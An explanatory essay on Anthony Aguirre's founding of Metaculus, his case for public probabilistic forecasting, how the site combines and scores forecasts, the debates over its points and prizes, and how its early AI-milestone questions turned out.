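# Anthony Aguirre, the founding of Metaculus, and the case for forecasting as a public good

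## The founding of Metaculus and Aguirre's case for it, 2014 to 2017

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public. Anyone can register and enter a probability from 0 to 100% on questions such as whether a self-driving taxi will be available by the end of 2018. The site combines the entries into one figure and scores the forecasters once the outcome is known. Most of the early questions concerned science and technology, and the founders hoped that decision-makers would consult the results.

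Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, founded Metaculus with Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist then at the same university, and Max Wainwright, a data scientist and former postdoctoral researcher. By Metaculus's own account, Laughlin had worked on predictions ranging from the milliseconds of high-frequency trading to the long-term stability of the solar system. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Metaculus launched in November 2015. In late December, *Scientific prediction markets* (PAH, 2015) introduced the site to members of an association of variable-star observers, with links to questions on undiscovered planets in the solar system and the naming of planets around other stars.

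In 2014 Aguirre had also founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with the physicist Max Tegmark and a few others. FLI is a nonprofit that tries to steer AI and other powerful technologies away from disaster. Aguirre told the podcast AXRP in 2025 that he started FLI and Metaculus together because anyone who hopes to steer the future needs some idea of what might happen and how their choices might change it. He also wanted a way to find the people who are good at working this out. He intended Metaculus to serve FLI and "everybody else who's thinking about the future". The name comes from the Mentaculus, a probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

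### From prediction to decision

Aguirre first set out his reasoning at length in January 2016, in the essay *Predicting the Future (of Life)*. He began with the example of someone choosing between jumping a ravine and climbing down into it. That person compares what would follow from each option, usually without noticing and usually well enough to survive. Aguirre argued that every decision involves a prediction like this, so better predictions should lead to better decisions.

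People have poor instincts about rare and unfamiliar events, and experts will not commit themselves to estimates. Aguirre illustrates this with an invented conversation in which a Concerned Scientist asks whether rapid warming could set off a runaway greenhouse effect and turn the Earth into another Venus. An Unconcerned Expert doesn't think it very likely. The scientist offers a choice of 0.0001%, 1% or 10%, and the expert repeats the same phrase. The highest of those figures is a hundred thousand times the lowest. With an answer this vague, nobody can compare the risk with that of an accidental nuclear war, or of a cult with an engineered virus, and decide which deserves more effort.

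A forecast that gives only a number is little better. In Jacqueline Ronson's *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, an interview for the magazine Inverse, Aguirre imagines a report that says automation will take 30% of jobs within 15 years. Readers can answer that it might be 5%, or that displaced workers have always found new jobs. Nothing supports the figure except its author's reasoning, so different assumptions give different answers, and people change the forecast to suit their agenda.

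Aguirre thought accountability was missing. If a system makes hundreds of forecasts and checks each one in public, an outsider can judge it by looking up how often events given a 90% probability have happened, without following the reasoning behind any forecast. He told Ronson that a policymaker can't do anything with the claim that automation will be "big", but can act on a statement that a particular group of people will, with 90% probability, be out of work.

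Aguirre argued that decisions depend on predictions, that a public record of predictions lets people judge which to trust, and that trusted predictions can improve decisions. The last step is the weakest, and he partly conceded this in the same interview. He said that people can make terrible decisions whatever data they have, but that the alternative is to choose at random.

### What a good forecast looks like

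In July 2017 Aguirre discussed forecasting on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch*. Critch was an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked as an algorithmic stock trader. Aguirre said a good prediction should be specific, probabilistic, precise and well calibrated.

A specific prediction leaves no room for argument afterwards about whether it came true, but writing one is harder than it sounds. In the comments to Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017), Aguirre described a Metaculus question about the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of scientists shows how near they think the world is to catastrophe. The question was worded in one place as whether the clock would advance, and in another as whether it would advance to two minutes before midnight. The clock then moved by half a minute,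 for the first time ever, so the two wordings had different answers. Aguirre added that people get much better at spotting such ambiguities beforehand with practice.

The argument for stating probabilities is that words leave them unclear. "I think it's going to rain" means 90% to one listener and 51% to another. Precision, in Aguirre's sense, means probabilities close to 0 or 100%, or a narrow range for an unknown quantity. His essay calls this "resolution", a word that forecasters also use for the settling of a question. Calibration is how well the probabilities match what happens. Out of a hundred events given a 90% probability, about ninety should occur.

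Precision and calibration are in tension. In the essay's examples, someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but not at all precise, while the people who felt sure of winning a $1.5 billion jackpot were completely precise but badly calibrated. Aguirre said on the podcast that it is easy to be calibrated by giving everything 50%, but that works only if about half of the events happen. The safe but useless forecast is the usual frequency of such events. Skilled forecasters move away from that frequency and are still right as often as they claim. Claims made with certainty also need checking. The essay lists the date of the next total solar eclipse over the United States among the things we know about the future, but it gives the date as 14 August 2017 instead of 21 August.

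Critch said on the podcast that calibration is a property of a forecaster or a forecasting method, not of a single forecast. If you are 90% sure that John will be late and he arrives early, you can conclude only that you were somewhat wrong, though less so than if you had said 99%. The same applies to the 32% chance Metaculus gave to Britain voting to leave the European Union in 2016. Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* raised the miss with Aguirre, who replied that the aim was to give a probability, not a yes or no. He was right, but a bad forecaster could give the same reply, and only a long record of settled questions can distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

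In 2016, Science News reported that Metaculus had about 1,300 registered participants. It also reported a review of more than 2,000 of their predictions, in which events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. This was a respectable start, but many of the predictions were about the same events, so a few surprises could have changed the result substantially.

A record of this kind has most trouble with the events that worried Aguirre most. He asked Ronson's readers to consider whether nuclear war is 0.01% likely each year or 2%, a huge difference that even specialists find hard to pin down. No record could settle it directly: at 0.01%, ten thousand forecasts would produce one event on average. His remedy was to take the question apart. The essay sketches one route to a nuclear war through four smaller questions:

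- Will there be significant ethnic Russian protests in Estonia in the next five years?
- If so, will NATO significantly increase its forces there?
- If there are protests, will ten or more demonstrators die?
- If there are both more troops and violent protests, will the violence become a military conflict?

Multiplying the answers gives the chance of the whole sequence. With invented figures of 20%, 50%, 10% and 5%, that chance is 0.05%. People can think about each step far more easily than about "nuclear war", and some of the steps will be settled within a few years. But the multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and Aguirre's wording of the third question leaves out what NATO has done. Errors also multiply, so if all four figures are 1.5 times what they should be, the product is about five times what it should be. The sequence is also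 only one of many routes, and it ends at a conventional conflict, so reaching a nuclear one would take further steps. Aguirre compared the result to an ancient map, full of mistakes and blank regions but still much better than no map.

### Why many forecasters

On the podcast, Aguirre gave three reasons for wanting a crowd. One was that its members get practice, find out where they were wrong and learn to think more clearly. Another was that a large crowd contains more exceptional people: the best 1% of 10,000 is a hundred forecasters. This works only if forecasting is a lasting skill, since otherwise the top hundred are merely lucky. Aguirre said the site's data showed that people who had done well went on to do well. He could also point to the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls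 Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the project's best forecasters together beat the US intelligence community by about 30 percent.

The remaining reason, which he thought might be the most important, was statistical. Forecasters know different things and make different mistakes, and averaging their forecasts cancels many of the mistakes. Suppose that each person's forecast misses the best available estimate by about 20 percentage points, in no particular direction, and that the misses are unrelated. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of people, so the average of a hundred forecasts will miss by about 2 points. Metaculus at first used the median, the middle forecast, which has much the same effect but is less affected by extreme forecasts. In September 2016 Aguirre told Futurism's *Forecasting the Future* that although individuals often beat the community on single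 questions, over many questions "you are better off trusting the community than nearly any individual".

The calculation assumes that the forecasters' errors are unrelated. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because they read the same newspapers, the hundred together will miss by about 10 points, and adding another ten thousand people will hardly help. Aguirre explained this to Ronson as an experimental scientist would, saying that more data reduces noise but not systematic error. He did have a way to correct one systematic error. Only 85 or 90% of the things that users called 99% certain happened, whereas forecasts of 1% or 5% were about right. Someone with a few dozen forecasts would never detect such a pattern in their own record, but a site with thousands can measure it and correct for it, as Metaculus began to do in 2017. The correction works for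 habits that repeat from question to question, but not for a mistaken belief about one subject that nearly everyone shares.

Critch raised a related worry. A crowd can be wise about a question if its members have had reason to think about it, but almost nobody has a job that involves thinking for a solid hour about human extinction. He expected the crowd's average on such a question to be more accurate than a random individual's guess, but less accurate than the judgment of a group who had put in the time. Aguirre largely agreed, but said that knowledge of a field is far from enough. Although he knows a lot about black holes, he said, he would be worse at guessing how many citations a paper on them will get than someone who knew no physics and had counted citations. He wanted people with both kinds of competence, and admitted that they are hard to assemble.

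Metaculus users state their probabilities outright and stake only their reputations. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that will pay one dollar trades at 32 cents, the price implies a 32% chance of the event. The announcement to the variable-star observers called Metaculus a prediction market, and people have often made the same mistake since. Aguirre, who posts on the EA Forum as aaguirre, named American gambling and securities laws as the main obstacle to real prediction markets, and a site where no money is at stake avoids them.

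Metaculus also handles flawed questions better than a prediction market does. A commenter at Slate Star Codex who had ranked near the top of SciCast, an earlier market on science and technology, recalled a question about how far a football would travel when someone in a robotic exoskeleton kicked it at the opening of the World Cup in Brazil. A child grabbed the ball before it stopped. If the trades had been cancelled, people who had already sold their positions would have lost money. Aguirre replied that Metaculus moderators can declare a question ambiguous and nobody loses anything. A market must also show a price at all times, while Metaculus could hide the crowd's forecast until people had made up their own minds, which would keep their errors more independent. This was still only an idea in August 2017, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, was using his hand to cover the forecast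 on his screen.

### Acting on the number

Aguirre pointed to insurers and investors as models for how to use trustworthy probabilities from Metaculus. Insurers cannot tell which driver will crash but can set sensible premiums, and investors weigh a start-up's small chance of success against the large payoff. Both make many bets, so good calibration shows in their financial results. A government deciding whether to prepare for a particular war makes only one such bet. Weighing outcomes by their probability is still sensible, but the government will have no run of similar cases to show that its method was right.

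In August 2017, Aguirre wrote to Slate Star Codex that typical decision-makers want to know what *will* happen, and that odds of 60-40 or even 80-20 don't give them the certainty they want. He said they turn instead to a different question on which they feel they have good instincts, and that they distrust the numbers, which are sometimes "wrong". He didn't find this wholly irrational, because people have little reason to believe an analyst who gives a 70% chance of something hard to quantify without a solid mathematical model. Metaculus's answer was to ground the figure in the record of all the other questions on the site, which takes many people, questions and years.

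Making a decision requires conditional predictions, such as what happens if I jump and what happens if I climb down. Most of the early Metaculus questions asked simply whether something would happen, and better calibration would not close this gap in the argument. A forecast of whether SpaceX will launch for Mars in 2018 is useful to someone whose plans depend on the launch, but it doesn't show what any action would change. Aguirre's 2025 account of why he started the site includes conditional predictions, but they are harder to ask for and to score, because if nobody takes the action, there is no result to compare with the forecast.

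Aguirre gave Ronson an example of the gap. He said that the world may be right to spend a great deal on climate change, and that if an AI apocalypse is 10% as likely to cause catastrophe, "we should be spending like 10 percent of the money on that".

Aguirre's figure of a tenth is correct if the climate budget is about right, the two catastrophes would be equally bad, and money works equally well against both, with each doubling of either budget removing the same fraction of the original risk. A sensible planner would move money between the two until the last dollar spent on each prevented the same expected harm. Under these assumptions, that happens when the ratio of the budgets equals the ratio of the probabilities.

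Severity changes the answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a climate catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people, while an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance and would kill all 8 billion. The expected deaths are 10 million for climate and 80 million for AI, so the AI risk would deserve eight times as much money despite being a tenth as likely. If nobody has much idea how to make AI safer, and spending on it is only a twentieth as effective, the ratio falls from eight to 0.4, even though the probabilities haven't changed. A donor would also need to know what others already spend, since the first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually does more than the thousandth million.

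Aguirre was speaking loosely in an interview, and it would be unfair to treat the remark as his theory. By "catastrophe" he may have meant outcomes of equal severity, and he said outright in his January 2016 essay that those who want to do the most good should weight the size of an outcome by its probability. He later told AXRP that FLI's own grants go to important and underfunded work, which is a different rule from the one he gave Inverse. Still, the example shows that a spending decision depends on much besides the forecast. A trusted probability would have been a real improvement on the Unconcerned Expert, but whoever held the budget would still have had to estimate the harm and find out what the money could do.

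### Forecasts as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less of it for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Street lighting is a common example. Aguirre does not use the phrase in the 2016 essay, the Inverse interview or the 2017 podcast. Metaculus adopted it later, when it announced a large grant in 2022. The phrase sums up an aim Aguirre did state, which was to serve everybody who plans for the future, including FLI.

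Forecasts fit the first half of the definition well, since a million people can read the same probability of a pandemic without making it worth less to any of them. The exceptions are forecasts whose readers compete. Aguirre said of the stock market that anyone with a better forecast of a share price trades on it, which moves the price and removes the advantage. He referred people who wanted to know a company's value to the market, and intended Metaculus for questions that had no such mechanism.

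Metaculus's forecasts were open to everyone, as a public good must be, only because its founders chose to publish them. A website can easily put its forecasts behind a password or sell them to subscribers, which makes them what economists call a club good.

Making forecasts public can also do harm. Aguirre said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that when AI questions first went up on the site, the founders worried about what would happen if the forecasts became really trustworthy. If he became convinced that superintelligence was likely within ten years, he would want to think through how governments and companies would react before "shouting that information from the rooftops". Critch advised telling three trusted people first and widening the circle slowly. That advice is sensible for a dangerous discovery, but it is hard to follow on a site that shows its forecasts to everyone.

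Unlike a street lamp, a forecast may also be available to people who don't know how to use it. Years later, Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus wrote in *Predictions as Public Works Project* that newcomers "do not know what to do with a 75% forecast".

The label "public good" is most apt when it comes to money. People can enjoy a public good without paying, so few pay and there tends to be too little of it. The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent much of his career trying to get organisations to adopt prediction markets, doubted in the comments at Slate Star Codex that many people wanted to make forecasts just to be scored on them. He hoped instead that organisations would pay for answers to their own questions, and said that the hard part had been creating and keeping such support. Aguirre thought that a single company gets little from crowdsourcing because it has no crowd. In 2017 he was running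 Metaculus with people who had little time to spare, on what he guessed was a fiftieth of the government money that Tetlock's project had spent, and rewarding forecasters with points.

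## How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts, and how the rules changed

### From proposal to resolution

Any Metaculus user can propose a question. According to Wikipedia, it opens to the community after moderation. Each question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as the answer and when. It also has a closing date, after which nobody can enter or change a forecast, and a resolution date, when Metaculus declares the answer.

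*Will a successful proof of concept for a hyperloop be demonstrated by mid-2017?* is a typical early Metaculus question. A hyperloop is a proposed transport system in which pods would travel at high speed through a nearly airless tube. The question opened on 14 January 2016 and closed on 15 June, with 107 forecasters and a community prediction of 55%. Metaculus resolved it as No on 28 June 2017.

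Someone has to decide in advance what "successful" means and whether a short test track is enough. But criteria tight enough to prevent arguments can make a question measure something other than what people want to know. In *Covid 2/11: As Expected* (2021), Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a weekly review of the pandemic, complained about a Metaculus question on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. It would resolve as Yes only if US regulators authorised the vaccine within seven days of a scheduled meeting. If they moved the meeting or acted before it, Metaculus would cancel the question as ambiguous. Mowshowitz wanted to know whether regulators would authorise the vaccine at all, but the forecast mostly measured whether they would take more than a week to settle the details.

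Criteria can also become outdated. In *Mantic Monday* (2021), Scott Alexander noted that traders on the Foresight Exchange, a prediction market that opened in the 1990s, still gave the US government a 20% chance of collapsing by 2025. He guessed that they were really betting on gold, because one of the listed signs of collapse was a dollar so weak that an ounce of gold cost $2,500. Gold passed that price in August 2024, but the government had not collapsed.

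### Combining the forecasts

While a question is open, the site shows the community prediction. This was originally a simple median. Metaculus later gave recent forecasts more weight because many people enter a number and never return to it.

The Metaculus Prediction, introduced in June 2017, aimed to produce a more accurate prediction from the same forecasts. Aguirre described two methods on the Future of Life Institute podcast the following month, one of which was to give more weight to people with better records. For example, if three people forecast 60%, 70% and 90%, the median is 70%. If the person at 90% has the best record and counts double, the weighted average is 77.5%.

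The other method corrected for overconfidence by pulling very confident forecasts back towards the middle. Aguirre estimated on the podcast that when people on the site gave something a 95% probability, it typically happened about 80% of the time.

The Good Judgment Project adjusted its forecasts in the opposite direction, raising an average of 70% to perhaps 85%. The two adjustments are compatible because individuals tend to be too sure, but their average tends not to be sure enough when each of them holds a different piece of the evidence. Outsiders can't easily check how Metaculus balanced these effects because its algorithm is proprietary, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*.

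Metaculus hid the improved forecast until a question closed because Aguirre thought people would otherwise copy it. On the podcast, Critch wondered whether any method of combining forecasts would still work once its forecasts were published. The visible median had a milder form of the same weakness, which later caused problems.

Aguirre said these methods could do "a lot better than the median", but the gain measured later was small. The measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023) reports a score of 0.127 for the community prediction across the site's yes-or-no questions. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (2023) reports 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction, which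 makes its lead over a constant 50% forecast about 4% larger than the median's.

Nearly all the benefit, then, came from simply having a crowd. A forecaster who relied only on how earlier questions in the same category had turned out would have scored 0.247, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time, so knowing how often things happen in general does not explain the benefit. These scores depend heavily on which questions are included and when in a question's life the forecast counts. One reader who tried to reproduce the community's figure from the site's record page got 0.092.

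### The log score

All of Metaculus's scores for individual forecasters start from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If you say 80% and the event happens, you get ln 0.8, or about −0.22. If it doesn't happen, you get ln 0.2, or about −1.61, because you gave that outcome 20%. If you give an outcome 100%, you get 0 if it happens and minus infinity if it doesn't.

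The log score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* contrasts it with a plausible rule that isn't proper, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, an honest forecast of 17% that a fair die will land on six earns 0.72 on average, while a dishonest forecast of 5% earns 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

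This holds for every probability. If you believe the chance of yes is q and you state p, your expected log score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when you state exactly what you believe.

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the score if the forecaster is right but subtracts 2.3 if they are wrong. For numbers and dates, no exact value has its own probability, so Metaculus takes the logarithm of the forecaster's probability density at the true value. This score rises as the forecast clusters more tightly around that value.

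A forecast stands until its author changes it, and Metaculus averages the score over the question's scheduled life, counting zero for the time before the first forecast. If the question resolves early, the remaining days also count as zero. The zeros after resolution keep the rule proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, though the practice looks unfair to someone who was right. The *Scores FAQ* gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing a job at this week's review and, after surviving that, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If Metaculus averaged only over the days before resolution, Alex would do better to forecast 99% this week, because only this week's forecast would count if the job were lost at the review. The expected baseline score, a rescaled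 log score, would be +68 with the 99% forecast and +36 with the honest one. With the zeros included, the honest forecast has the higher expected score, +56 compared with +48.

Other platforms had missed this. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of Tetlock's project, could make 74% the best forecast for someone who believed the probability was 10%.

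### Points, and the dispute of 2021

A proper rule makes people honest about a forecast once they decide to make one. It doesn't tell them which questions to spend time on, or how much. Metaculus designed its original points to influence this too. Besides being proper, the points had to reward the community when it was right and pay well for correct dissent, and one wild forecast could not be allowed to upset everyone else's score. The formula was

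points = a × log₂(p / 0.5) + b × B

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The a term rewards being right, compared with saying 50%. The b term rewards beating the community: B is the result of small imaginary bets against every other forecaster. Both weights grew with the number of forecasters, N:

a = 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30)

b = 30 log₂(1 + N/30)

With 30 forecasters, a was 60 and b was 30. With 210, both were 90. Above 210, b was larger than a, so competition with other forecasters counted more toward the score.

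Mowshowitz joined the site in February 2021 because he thought 90% was far too low for the Johnson & Johnson question. He then saw that another question offered him points whatever he predicted. "Everything's made up and the points don't matter," he wrote, and more or less gave up on Metaculus. Ross Rheingans-Yoo worked through the scoring formula on his blog and made the same objection.

The free points came from the bets, in which each forecaster bet at the odds implied by another person's forecast. Suppose you say 50%, and two others say 30% and 70%. You bet on yes against the person at 30% and on no against the person at 70%, each time risking 0.3 to win 0.7. One bet must win and the other must lose, so you make 0.4 whatever happens. Your 50% forecast scores zero on the a term, so you keep the whole profit. It doesn't have to come from the other two forecasters, because they also bet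 at odds that other people set. The three results always add up to 0.8, which the site creates. When the crowd is near 90%, a surprise loses more points on the a term than the bets bring in, so only some questions gave everyone points.

Alexander objected that someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would collect more points than someone who spent an hour researching one. On PredictIt, a prediction market with real money, the careless forecaster would lose a lot.

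Aguirre replied on 27 February in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (2021). As Alexander summarised the case, Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, so the scoring should award slightly more points than it deducts. Accurate forecasters would still earn far more. Anyone who wanted points without effort would do best to copy the existing forecast, which would leave that forecast unchanged.

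The defence holds only until new information arrives. Suppose 40 people have studied a question, 60 have copied their forecast of 36%, and news then moves the 40 to 95%. The simple median stays at 36% until some of the copiers return and update. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily helps, but Sempere and Lawsen thought that people lazy enough to copy were also the least likely to update, and that this made the community prediction slow to respond.

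The effect on the rankings was easier to see. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, the forecaster elifland reported ranking fifth on recently resolved questions after forecasting on almost all of them, despite scoring slightly worse than the community. On a larger set of questions, scored at the time of resolution, elifland did slightly better than the community and admitted that this weakened the point. Sempere and Lawsen found at least one member of the all-time top ten who had done worse per question than the community prediction. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median.

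David Manheim, who forecast for both Metaculus and the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, defended the points. He said the company's paid forecasters could also earn money by guessing the median, and that a copied forecast is still evidence that one more person knows of no reason to disagree. Mowshowitz answered that this sounded like seeking more predictions for their own sake.

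Another reply in the discussion explained that ranking people by their average score is also flawed, because anyone can get an excellent average Brier score by choosing a hundred questions whose answers are nearly certain. Sempere and Lawsen showed that a forecaster whose Brier score averages 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90% to protect that average, even when they know the probability exactly. Ranking by total score instead rewards answering more questions, so no single ranking would have satisfied everyone.

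The critics were right that the points were a poor guide to skill. The points probably did only modest harm to the forecasts, because the Metaculus Prediction weighted forecasters by their track records. Aguirre had defended free points as a way to get more people forecasting, but they drove Mowshowitz away and made Alexander less keen to take part.

### Prizes

Prize money made the incentives worse. When a tournament pays only the top few places, forecasting accurately is not always the best way to win a prize. If everyone else favors the likely result, a forecaster who bets on a surprise will usually lose but will sometimes win outright.

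Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions under Metaculus's rules, with 30 ordinary competitors and one perfect forecaster who knew the true spread of possible outcomes. When the perfect forecaster reported honestly, it finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. A competitor picked at random would do so nearly 10% of the time, so perfect knowledge added less than four percentage points. Distorting one forecast raised the perfect forecaster's rate to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The last two figures are the best results from many trial distortions, so they may be slightly too high. After about ten questions, the benefit of distorting a forecast was much smaller.

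Prizes also discouraged people from sharing what they knew. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less than before, especially in tournaments with prize money. The organisers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress had to require at least three comments from each participant.

### Baseline and peer scores

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced points with two separate scores. The baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For a yes-or-no question it is

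baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is again the probability given to the actual outcome. Saying 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. The peer score compares the forecast with everyone else's:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln pᵢ)

where each pᵢ is the probability that one other forecaster gave to the same outcome. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

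Suppose four people forecast the same question at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and none of them changes their forecast. They would score as follows.

| Forecast | Baseline if yes | Baseline if no | Peer if yes | Peer if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −33 | +55 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | −9 | +25 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +12 | −13 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +30 | −67 |

If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% expects a baseline score of 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. A forecaster who says 95% would score +93 for a yes but −332 for a no, an average of only about +8. The 95% forecast will still score higher four times out of five, because it does better whenever the answer is yes.

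The hyperloop question shows how much the two measures can differ. When Metaculus applied the new scores to old questions, the community forecast on this one got a baseline score of −11.5 and a peer score of +30.0. The baseline score was negative because the community had leaned slightly towards something that didn't happen, so a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better. The peer score was positive because most individual forecasters had leaned further in the same direction.

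Metaculus ranks people on one leaderboard by the average of their peer scores and on another by the sum of their baseline scores. The peer average addresses the complaint that the old rules rewarded volume, because making many careless forecasts no longer puts someone ahead of a more careful forecaster. It also removes the reward for picking easy questions, because everyone else finds them easy too. The baseline total still rewards frequent forecasting, but its leaderboard is presented only as a measure of accuracy and output combined.

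Forecasters can still sometimes earn points regardless of the outcome. If two people say 30% and 70%, a third who says 50% gets a peer score of about +9 whatever happens, though those points now come from the other two. Forecasters can also still gain by copying the community prediction, which Metaculus acknowledges has a positive peer score on average because it is better than most of the forecasts that go into it. To counter this, Metaculus added an initial period to its tournaments in November 2021 during which the community prediction is hidden, which had been only an idea in 2017.

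Peer scores don't encourage people to share their reasoning, because the scores add up to zero across forecasters, so helping a rival lowers the helper's own score. Metaculus began to award medals for comments, based on how many other users had upvoted them, which gives people some separate credit for explaining their reasoning.

Since March 2024, tournaments have paid prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, with nothing for a negative total. Prizes no longer drop sharply below third place, but squaring still rewards risk-taking. A certain total of 100 gives a square of 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 gives an average square of 20,000. The remedy, as Sempere and Lawsen's simulation suggested, is to ask more questions. The square of a good forecaster's expected total grows with the square of the number of questions, while the bonus from luck grows only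 in proportion to the number. This depends on the questions being independent, and ten questions about the same election count for little more than one. Under the version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* in force in August 2026, organisers can therefore give less weight to questions whose answers are likely to move together.

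## The early questions about AI and catastrophe, and how they turned out

AI was one of Metaculus's first subjects. One of the top-rated questions of the site's opening months, *Will an AI successfully masquerade as human for 20 questions by 2017?*, drew 177 forecasters. Their last community prediction was 35%, and the answer was no. But the baseline score, which covers the whole time a question is open, was −19.4. A constant forecast of 56% would have scored the same, so at some stage the crowd must have thought an AI would probably succeed.

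Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), about the board game Go, opened on 22 December 2015. A month later Google DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in October. That match was too early to count, but the news moved the forecast from 30% to 90%, according to Scott Alexander's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and the question resolved as Yes. Despite the final forecast of 90%, the baseline score was −4.4, because the question had been open for about five weeks before the news and five weeks after it, and the low early forecasts offset the high later ones.

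In March, after AlphaGo had won the first two games against Lee, Metaculus asked *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* The 73 forecasters settled on 25%, which is equivalent to giving Lee about a 9% chance in each game. He won one of the three, and AlphaGo won the match four games to one, as Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports. The result went against the forecasters, as it had when they doubted the machine in December, but two questions are too few to establish a pattern.

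In January 2017 Metaculus opened a series of 16 questions on AI. *When will AI arrive?* (2017), which announced the series, said credible researchers' estimates for the arrival of human-level AI ranged from ten years to never. Metaculus planned to collect forecasts from people with insight, weight them by track record and watch how they changed. The questions covered robot assembly workers, self-driving trucks, speech transcription, poker, the video games StarCraft 2 and Angry Birds, and World Cup football, among other subjects. The most ambitious question concerned an AI that could write programs as capable as the people who program AI.

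Some of these milestones depended on whether anyone would try to reach them. In 2019 a user called SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 asked *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, with possible dates up to 30 November 2023. The 154 forecasters expected it to happen later than that, and they were right. A question about Angry Birds was still open years after the series began, with a median forecast of May 2026. AI could do much harder things by then, but presumably no leading laboratory had much reason to train a system to play the game.

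A user called Anthony, presumably Aguirre, opened the longest-running question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, in December 2016. The test is an exam, whose wording appears in *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a play-money market with an earlier deadline. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult other people.

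In November 2025, about 2,800 forecasters gave this a 96% chance. A year earlier, Anthony's question had a median of 97.5% but a mean of only 83.2%, because many forecasters were far less confident than the median. Half of the forecasts were at 97.5% or above, so the other half must have averaged about 67%.

### The moving date of weakly general AI

In January 2020 Anthony added *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It requires one unified system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

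- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- Do well on the Winograd Challenge, a set of language comprehension problems.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
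- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms.

Developers can demonstrate such a system or make a credible statement that they have one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote, under rules that Our World in Data (2023) reprinted. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges accept the system later.

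The median date fell quickly at first. It was 2036 when Alexander wrote about it in February 2021. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a comparison of several groups' forecasts, gives it as 2028 on 31 October 2022. By July 2023 it was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, according to a news item in Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023).

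The forecast date for weakly general AI then stopped getting closer. In December 2024 Metaculus showed a median of 11 December 2026, with half of the probability between September 2025 and October 2029. In July 2025 the median was 2 May 2027, and in late October it was 17 October 2027. Each median was about two years away at the time.

AI had kept advancing over those ten months. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and teaches at the Wharton business school, argued that it had already met three of the four criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The rules require a single model to meet all the criteria, but a later model could presumably manage those three. By then January 2026 had passed and the question was still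 open. Its forecast had come to depend heavily on when someone would get a general-purpose model through the Atari game and announce it.

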